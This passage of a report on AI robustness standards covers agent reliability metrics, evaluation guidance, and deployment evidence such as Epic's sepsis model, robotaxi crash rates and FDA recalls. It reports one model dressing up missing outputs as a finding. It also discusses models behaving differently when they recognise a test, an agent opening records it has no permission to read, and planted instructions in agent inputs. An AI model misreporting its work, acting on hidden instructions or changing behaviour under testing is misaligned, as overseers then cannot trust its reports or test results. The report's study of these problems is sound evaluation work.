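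Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. Much of the Commission's visible work on evaluation concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which fall under a different chapter of the Act. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released six outside studies on these models, including Vanschoren (2025), *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. The EU has also opened a research call on ways to assess the models' capabilities and risks (CORDIS, *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*). MLex reports a 9 million euro tender for technical support in assessing systemic risks (*Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*), but none of these projects provides a robustness test that the provider of a pneumonia classifier could use.

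The proposal closest to Article 15 was EURAMET's 2025 research topic. It called for metrics of accuracy and robustness, benchmark procedures based on standardised real-world datasets, and at least three use cases from medicine, other high-risk applications or measurement services. A project could have received up to 2.6 million euros from the EU over a maximum of three years, and was to pass its results to SC 42 and JTC 21.

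EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation* marks the topic as "Not Funded". At least one group had probably applied, since the same list uses "No bid" for a topic without applicants. A separate topic on AI benchmark data for neurodegenerative diseases also went unfunded. The list gives no reasons, and the decision can't be attributed to the Commission alone, because the EURAMET website describes the partnership as co-funded by the EU and the participating states.

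The measurement institutes are still working on the subject. EURAMET's *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science* announced an online workshop for autumn 2026 on commonly agreed metrics for assessing AI, with results intended to inform a research call in 2027. If projects from that call run for three years, as the 2025 topic allowed, they will finish in 2030 at the earliest, after the robustness duty for medical devices begins in August 2028.

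## Testing language models and AI agents

Researchers designed most robustness tests for classifiers, which attach one label to each input. A language model produces free text, and an AI agent uses a language model to take actions with software tools over several steps. Suppose the second hospital buys an agent to follow up its chest X-rays. The agent reads each radiologist's report, decides whether the patient needs another scan, books a slot in the hospital's calendar and writes to the patient. The inequality m(D) − m(D_t) ≤ e still makes sense for this agent, but every part of it is harder to specify.

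### Where the classifier definitions stop fitting

Calculating the score m requires marking each output right or wrong. A hundred different letters could all correctly tell a patient to come on Tuesday at nine, but a program that compared each one with a reference answer would mark nearly all of them wrong. Testers therefore ask people to grade the letters, which is slow, or another language model, which makes mistakes.

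The set of changes T is also harder to define for text than for images. A tester can limit an image perturbation to 8/255 of the colour range, and any laboratory can apply the same limit. Changes in wording have no comparable scale. Deleting one character from "16 weeks" to make "6 weeks" alters the instruction, while "book follow-up film, 6 weeks" and "please arrange another X-ray in a month and a half" mean the same but share almost no words. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same are themselves language models.

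Even m(D), the score under normal conditions, varies between runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, but some remains because a busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which changes how it rounds numbers.

Finally, an agent's errors build up. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds 0.99^50 ≈ 61% of the time. Real steps are not independent. For example, a wrong patient number in step three affects everything after it.

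Engineers usually define reliability as performance without failure for a given time under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) explains why this definition is also difficult to apply to AI agents. It can be unclear whether an agent has failed, for example when it books the right slot after opening the wrong patient's record. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and the web pages and software around it keep changing. The paper proposes 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that testers can calculate now, rather than a new definition.

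### Agreement across repeated runs

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed in all of eight runs with probability

0.9^8 ≈ 43%.

If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs, the probability that it succeeds at least once in eight runs is 1 − 0.1^8, or practically 100%. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep the one that works. For a hospital's booking agent, pass^k is more suitable, because eight patients with the same request should all get an appointment. To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight runs, the agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% per run.

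The figure of 43% assumes that every request is equally difficult. A second agent might always succeed on nine kinds of request out of ten and always fail on the tenth. It would also average 90%, so a tester who runs each request once couldn't tell the two agents apart. But the second agent would succeed in all eight runs on 90% of the requests. It would also be much easier to manage, because the hospital could find the tenth kind of request and give it to a clerk.

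Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency. For each task t, the tester finds the share of runs that succeed, p_t, and then averages over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1 to the score, and a task it completes half the time contributes 0. An agent that always completes six tasks in ten and always fails the other four scores 1. An agent that completes each task 60% of the time has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. An agent that always fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

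The number of runs also affects the result. With five runs per task, as in the study, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each task will score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its observed success rate over five runs will differ from 50%. A standard that used this measure would have to fix the number of runs or correct for it. Readers also found a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, which is a good reason for a committee to test a new formula before adopting it.

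The other consistency measures compare the types and order of an agent's actions, and track how much its cost and running time vary. Order matters to an auditor who has to reconstruct what happened, but the hospital may not care whether the agent checks the calendar before or after the patient's address.

### Rephrasing, tool errors and hostile content

To measure stability under rephrasing, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five alternative versions of each instruction. They divided the agent's accuracy on those versions by its accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% therefore scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

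The ratio can be close to 1 even when rephrasing changes many individual outcomes. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 requests in their original wording and 80 after rephrasing, but 15 of the original successes become failures and 15 failures become successes. The ratio is 1, although the outcome changed for 30 requests. A tester should also report the share of requests whose outcome changed, after allowing for how often outcomes change when the wording stays the same.

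The score depends on who or what writes the rephrasings. GPT-4o's may be tidier than a tired doctor's notes. As with motion blur, two laboratories are likely to agree on the score only if the standard supplies the rephrasings or specifies how to produce them.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the same ratio for two other kinds of change. In the first test, they make tools fail with a fixed probability of 20%, for example by returning an error or rejecting a login. If the hospital's calendar times out, a good agent tries again or alerts a clerk rather than writing to the patient about a slot it never booked. In the second test, they rename fields and change data formats without changing the content.

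Recovering from errors greatly improves an agent's success rate on long tasks. If the agent in the 50-step example notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 61% to about 90%.

Hostile content needs a separate test, because the study covers only natural variation and accidental faults. An agent may read emails, documents and web pages written by outsiders, who can include text meant to be taken as an instruction. A tester can plant such text and count how often the agent acts on it. The report should also give the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has terms for what the test attacker can do.

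For attacks, the most relevant measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a hostile message works only 2% of the time, an attacker who sends 50 of them has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A single-attempt success rate is therefore of little use unless the standard also limits the number of attempts or requires the agent's operator to detect them.

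### Calibration and severity

The hospital could accept an imperfect agent if it reliably flagged its doubtful cases for a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues test this by asking each agent, after it finishes a task, how confident it is that it succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence.

Calibration alone is not enough to judge an agent's confidence reports. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One reports 70% confidence on every task, while the other reports 95% on every success and 30% on every failure. The first is perfectly calibrated, but only the second agent's reports distinguish successes from failures.

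| Measure (1 is best) | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score, as the study scales it | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk choose which bookings to check. The second agent's confidence is too low for its successes and too high for its failures, but a clerk who checked every booking below 50% would find every error. Discrimination is AUROC, the ranking measure from the medical studies, applied to successes and failures. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

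The severity of a failure matters as well. The study's safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits four minor ones. A hospital would hardly regard one disclosed medical record as equal to four badly formatted letters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, and a standard would do better to report severe violations as a separate count.

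### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

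Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The components moved differently:

- **Consistency** remained low. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
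- **Robustness** to tool errors and changed formats was already close to the maximum for most models. Rephrasing caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models.
- **Calibration** improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

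Reliability plausibly lags behind capability, but the overall score is weak evidence for this. Tool errors and changed formats make up two-ninths of that score, and a measure near its maximum cannot rise much. Accuracy and the reliability score are also on different scales, so any difference between their slopes depends partly on how the researchers built those scales. However, better accuracy should raise the predictability component even if agents are no better at spotting their failures. On the study's scale, for example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

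Consistency and discrimination are better evidence because both had plenty of room to improve. Making agents more accurate did not automatically make their behavior more repeatable.

Part of the study uses only 26 tasks, so a success rate of 80% there has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, and repeating the same tasks only partly reduces it. The study ran each benchmark with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested are several releases behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the findings describe a trend up to mid-2026 and not the best agents on sale now.

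### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on its own work as well as on public benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks that include graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Staff grade the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task to the model, and anything less means a person would have to reject or revise the result.

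In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 performed about equally well on both the benchmarks and the work tasks. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Both averaged 65% on the work tasks.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the next versions in November. They again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

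This is good evidence that a tie on a benchmark index doesn't imply a tie in a particular job. It is weaker evidence about which model is better overall, because the tasks come from one small employer and another might value different strengths. The scores are also hard to compare over time. Epoch dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and removing solved tasks lowers the average of a model that would have passed them.

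A failure by GPT-6 Astra shows why self-assessment matters in open-ended work. The model ran a pilot experiment with the limit on answer length set too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An accuracy score would count this as an ordinary failed task, even though the report would mislead anyone who trusted it.

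The hospital can copy Epoch's method with modest effort. Its booking clerks could write down what they check in a colleague's work, grade 100 of the agent's bookings against that list, and repeat each request several times.

### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts a system's behaviour in use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A language model can also behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it, if it detects signs that the situation is artificial.

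*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest it is being evaluated. Such cues are unlikely in real use. Suppose a new version of the hospital's agent opens records it has no permission to read in 3% of test scenarios, down from 40% for the old version, but also remarks more often that it may be in a test. The drop may be mostly due to better behaviour, or partly due to better recognition of tests, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

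Testers can compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. If the results match, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The hospital could make its tests harder to recognise by using old requests in a copy of its real calendar instead of invented patients with names like "Test Smith".

### What standards bodies offer so far

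The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Its second part, a technical specification published in 2025, explains how to apply the general software-testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. It covers how testers plan, design and document tests in response to risks, but sets no pass mark for robustness. Other parts of the programme cover red teaming and systems that answer text prompts with text. The part on text prompts would be a natural place for a measure of how stable a system's answers are when prompts are rephrased.

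NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments. The draft concentrates on capability, but NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness.

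Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and to add tests with rephrased instructions and questions about the agent's confidence. The group is recommending its own methods, but the arithmetic of repeated runs supports the first request whichever formula NIST chooses. The main objection is cost, because the group's protocol needs at least 12 runs per task where a simple benchmark needs one.

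A companion publication, AI 800-3, comes closer to specifying a method. NIST applied a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates how accurate a language model would be on a wider set of similar questions, and separates the uncertainty into its sources. This helps a tester decide whether a difference between two language models is real, but it doesn't specify which changes in wording or conditions to test. NIST is also piloting ARIA, a programme that combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA measures the "technical and contextual robustness" of language models under varied real-world conditions.

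The third set of guidance is the July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network connects government AI institutes and agencies from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, with the European Union. It wrote the document for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and built on NIST's draft. Several of its practices address the problems of free text and varying output:

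- Evaluators should check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample.
- They should run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
- They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from a separate set.
- If a model mentions that it may be in a test, they should report this and discuss how it affects the result.

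These practices do not define a metric. The document lets the evaluator choose how to combine repeated runs, as long as the report states the choice. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs, an evaluator could follow the document and report 90% as the success rate per run, 43% as the chance of succeeding in all of eight runs, or almost 100% as the chance of succeeding in at least one of them.

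Its scope also excludes agents and red teaming, which the network leaves to other publications, although it says many of the practices apply to agents too. Much of the advice is about finding prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. That suits capability tests, but a carefully tuned prompt can hide the sensitivity to wording that a robustness test should find. This sensitivity matters in practice because, for example, a doctor typing a hurried request will not use the evaluator's best prompt.

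The network also warns that hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance after compressing it to save money. A test result therefore applies only to a particular version on a particular service. This is awkward for firms that build products on someone else's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on the AI Act's requirements for software that screens job applicants. They explain that the final system's builder is responsible for its conformity, even if the model's supplier withholds the technical information needed to demonstrate it.

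Repeated tests of the finished product can fill part of that gap, because they need no access to the inside of the model. A committee could require testers to run each task eight times and report the average success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed all eight times, and the same two figures after rephrasing. The committee would not have to agree on a pass mark first. From the four numbers, the hospital could see whether an agent with a 90% average fails on a few identifiable requests or on any of them at random.

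## Checking standards against evidence from deployment

A test before sale predicts how a system will perform, and records of real use show whether the prediction was right. Such records also reduce the problem of language models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Four kinds are common:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation, in which independent researchers run the system on a new site's data | accuracy under that site's conditions | other sites, later changes, and whether anyone benefits |
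| Drift monitoring, in which users track inputs, outputs or accuracy over time | that something has changed | often the cause, and accuracy itself if nobody confirms the right answers |
| Incident reports | how a failure happened, including failures that no tester imagined | how often it happens |
| Failure rates, which divide failures by the amount of use | whether one system fails more often than another | the causes, and failures that nobody counts |

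### Why counts need a measure of exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or X-rays read. If people use a system N times, it fails with probability p each time, and someone reports a share r of the failures, the expected number of reports is

N × p × r.

A rising count can therefore mean a worse system, a more popular one or more diligent reporting.

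Suppose one hospital records 12 pneumonias that the classifier missed in a year, and another records four. The first hospital used it on 24,000 X-rays and the second on only 2,000, so the second has four times as many misses per X-ray. But if 1,200 patients at the first hospital had pneumonia and 400 at the second, the classifier missed 1% of cases at both. Misses per patient with pneumonia is the better measure here, because the classifier can't miss a pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have one. This comparison still fails if one hospital rechecks every X-ray and the other waits for complaints.

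### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

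A University of Michigan team then tested the model on 38,455 stays at its hospital in 2018 and 2019. The team's 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alarms in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, which is when an alarm would help most.

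Part of the gap arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined success differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. In the notation of the first section, both the metric m and the data D changed, so the drop to 0.63 does not measure robustness alone.

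Comparisons between hospitals are cleaner. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 results for the first version and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine came from one study, which found 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at two others. All 11 were below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere varied even more, from 0.47 to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

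The pandemic added drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker, so the share would have risen to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Whether or not they were correct, the alerts overwhelmed nurses at Michigan, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

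Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and this time the outside results were similar or better:

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold for 60% sensitivity | Precision at that threshold | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
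|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The study left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. The last column counts those patients as missed. A hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" might not realise that, at Michigan, this means detecting 42% of all patients with sepsis.

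The second version beat the first on the same patients at every site, so the improvement is real. The thresholds show why a standard shouldn't fix one alert score for all hospitals. Results also depend on whether they are counted per patient or per score. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2% of individual high scores came in the four hours before its onset.

The patient mix also affects the AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits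 after which the patient went home, and those patients are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill. Weekly checks over five and a half months found no drift.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations, many with several hospitals, still used the first.

No approval test seems to have applied to either version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices before sale, but a law of December 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA issued its first final guidance on this exemption in September 2022, according to its slides, four years after Epic's first release. It revised the guidance in January 2026. The training provider CITI Program reads the new text as treating time-critical sepsis alerts as devices, whereas National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the language classifying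 them that way. Another company won the first clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor in May 2026, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

A metric standard could have exposed the weakness in the first version of Epic's sepsis model if it had required tests at hospitals outside the development data and a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on what doctors had already done. The original figures would probably have met a process standard that let Epic choose the test hospitals and the definition.

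A model's accuracy doesn't establish whether it helps patients. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive-care transfers and deaths, averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality fell by 18% when one hospital group connected the index to automatic calls for emergency teams. The benefit came from the calls and the teams together, so a test of the software alone could not have predicted it.

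### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless cars have unusually good exposure data because every car records its mileage. But the 95% reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports also depends on the human crash rate it uses for comparison. Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, so a national average that includes rural roads and motorways would be a poor match. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, many of them Waymo staff, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

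Differences in reporting can distort comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. American safety officials estimate that police never record about 32% of injury crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs. Suppose police records show three injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi company reports 3.5. The robotaxis' crash rate appears 17% higher, but correcting for unrecorded crashes raises the human rate to about 4.4, which makes the robotaxis' rate about 21% lower.

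Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted insurance claims instead of using police records. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Crash rates are an incomplete measure of safety because they don't count dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo has a low crash rate, but in December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin.

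Compliance with federal vehicle standards could not have predicted Waymo's record or revealed the school-bus fault. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no tests of how automated software drives, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. California also requires permits, which it had issued to both Waymo and its rival Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. A test of what the car does after a collision might have revealed the problem, but only if the test's designers had thought to include one.

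### Recalls of medical AI after approval

The FDA has authorised most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no clinical trial. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai and colleagues checked 950 authorised AI devices against the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

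Many of these faults therefore appeared soon after a device passed the approval test. Most of the recalled devices reached the market without a clinical trial, which suggests the test was too weak. But a recall is a decision by a company or regulator, and some recalls fix minor faults. A device with no recalls may be excellent, or it may have few users and a maker that doesn't investigate complaints.

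Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may test less carefully, or hospitals may use their products far more. The recall records can't separate the two explanations because they don't include how many patients' scans each device read. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues similarly judged the FDA's database of adverse events insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices.

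For the pneumonia classifier, 510(k) would catch the failure on portable machines only if the maker's evidence included images from them.

### What the new reporting systems collect

Two duties in the AI Act could give standards committees evidence from deployment. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). For medical devices, however, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Missed pneumonias would be reported under the separate rules on medical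 devices, and only if someone noticed them.

India's TEC, whose planned robustness rating centred on recovery time, has finished a voluntary standard for reporting AI incidents in telecom networks. Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026) describes 30 key fields covering the application, the technology, the impact and the cause. TEC's head said the standard provides no "mitigation mechanism" for the failures it records.

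The international equivalent is ISO/IEC 25870, which grew out of the 29 criteria in OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the standard's project editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The draft counts near misses as incidents. It deliberately leaves out who must report, to whom, and what makes an event reportable. Two countries could therefore adopt identical forms and still produce incident counts that aren't comparable.

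Existing databases define incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) contrasts the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harms and near harms, with AIAAIC, which requires the event to become public. If a hospital fixed a faulty classifier without disclosing the fault, the event could count as an incident for the AI Incident Database but not for AIAAIC.

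NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarizes a workshop and is not a reporting system. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people took part in May, and future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST's *AI Incident Management* separates attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunctions.

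None of the four appears to record, beside the failure, which standard the system had met:

| Source of evidence | Status | Link to the standard a system had met |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | law, for high-risk systems | indirect, through the provider's declaration of conformity |
| TEC incident standard | voluntary | none among the fields TEC has described |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | working draft | none among the announced categories |
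| NIST IR 8621 | workshop report | none; it collects no incidents |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's declaration of conformity must list the harmonised standards it relied on. An authority that receives an incident report can therefore look up which standards were used, and this could connect evidence from deployment to the standards themselves. But someone has to do this for every report and publish any patterns, and the Act doesn't assign that job to a standards committee.

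While ISO/IEC 25870 is still a draft, it would be easy to add a field that directly records the standard's number and edition, the version of the system tested, and the result. The editors want to stay compatible with the OECD's list, but they have already expanded from 29 elements to 36. Another field should record exposure, such as the number of uses. StandICT.eu's *AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970, a final draft on recording events in AI systems, and logs of these events could supply that number.

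### Rare failures and confidential records

Better forms will not help much if companies keep their failures secret. According to slides on the AI Incident Database that NIST published, companies need records of malfunctions to improve their products, but those records can be used against them in product-liability cases. The slides suggest starting with governments, which use many AI systems and have their own interest in learning about failures. The American research centre CSET proposes a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

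Failures may also be too rare to show whether a standard works. Confirming that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of trials, though very few failures can be enough to refute the claim. For example, Boeing had estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of such events in that time would have been at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 20,000.

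Investigators could compare the battery failures with the approval record, because an aircraft's certification documents identify the rules its design had to meet. They found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell. In 2014 they recommended testing for these effects with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. An industry standard revised in 2017 includes a test of whether a battery can contain severe overheating.

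Aviation also handles confidentiality better. Pilots and controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. NASA warns against using the number of voluntary reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, but the descriptions still help investigators find causes.

Medical devices have a weaker version of the same link. The FDA's form for manufacturers' incident reports has a field for the device's clearance number, and the clearance file can identify the standards the maker declared. Reports have also led to tougher requirements. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body. It couldn't calculate a failure rate because it had no count of infusions, but the reports described recurring faults in software, alarms and batteries. In 2010 it began asking makers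 for more evidence before clearing new pumps.

AI software changes more often than an aircraft or a pump, so a report is of little use without the version number. For the pneumonia classifier, a useful file would contain the software version, the edition of the standard, the scanners used in the test and the number of X-rays read on each type of scanner since the test. If the miss rate were high on portable scanners and the standard's test had not included them, the committee would know to add them.
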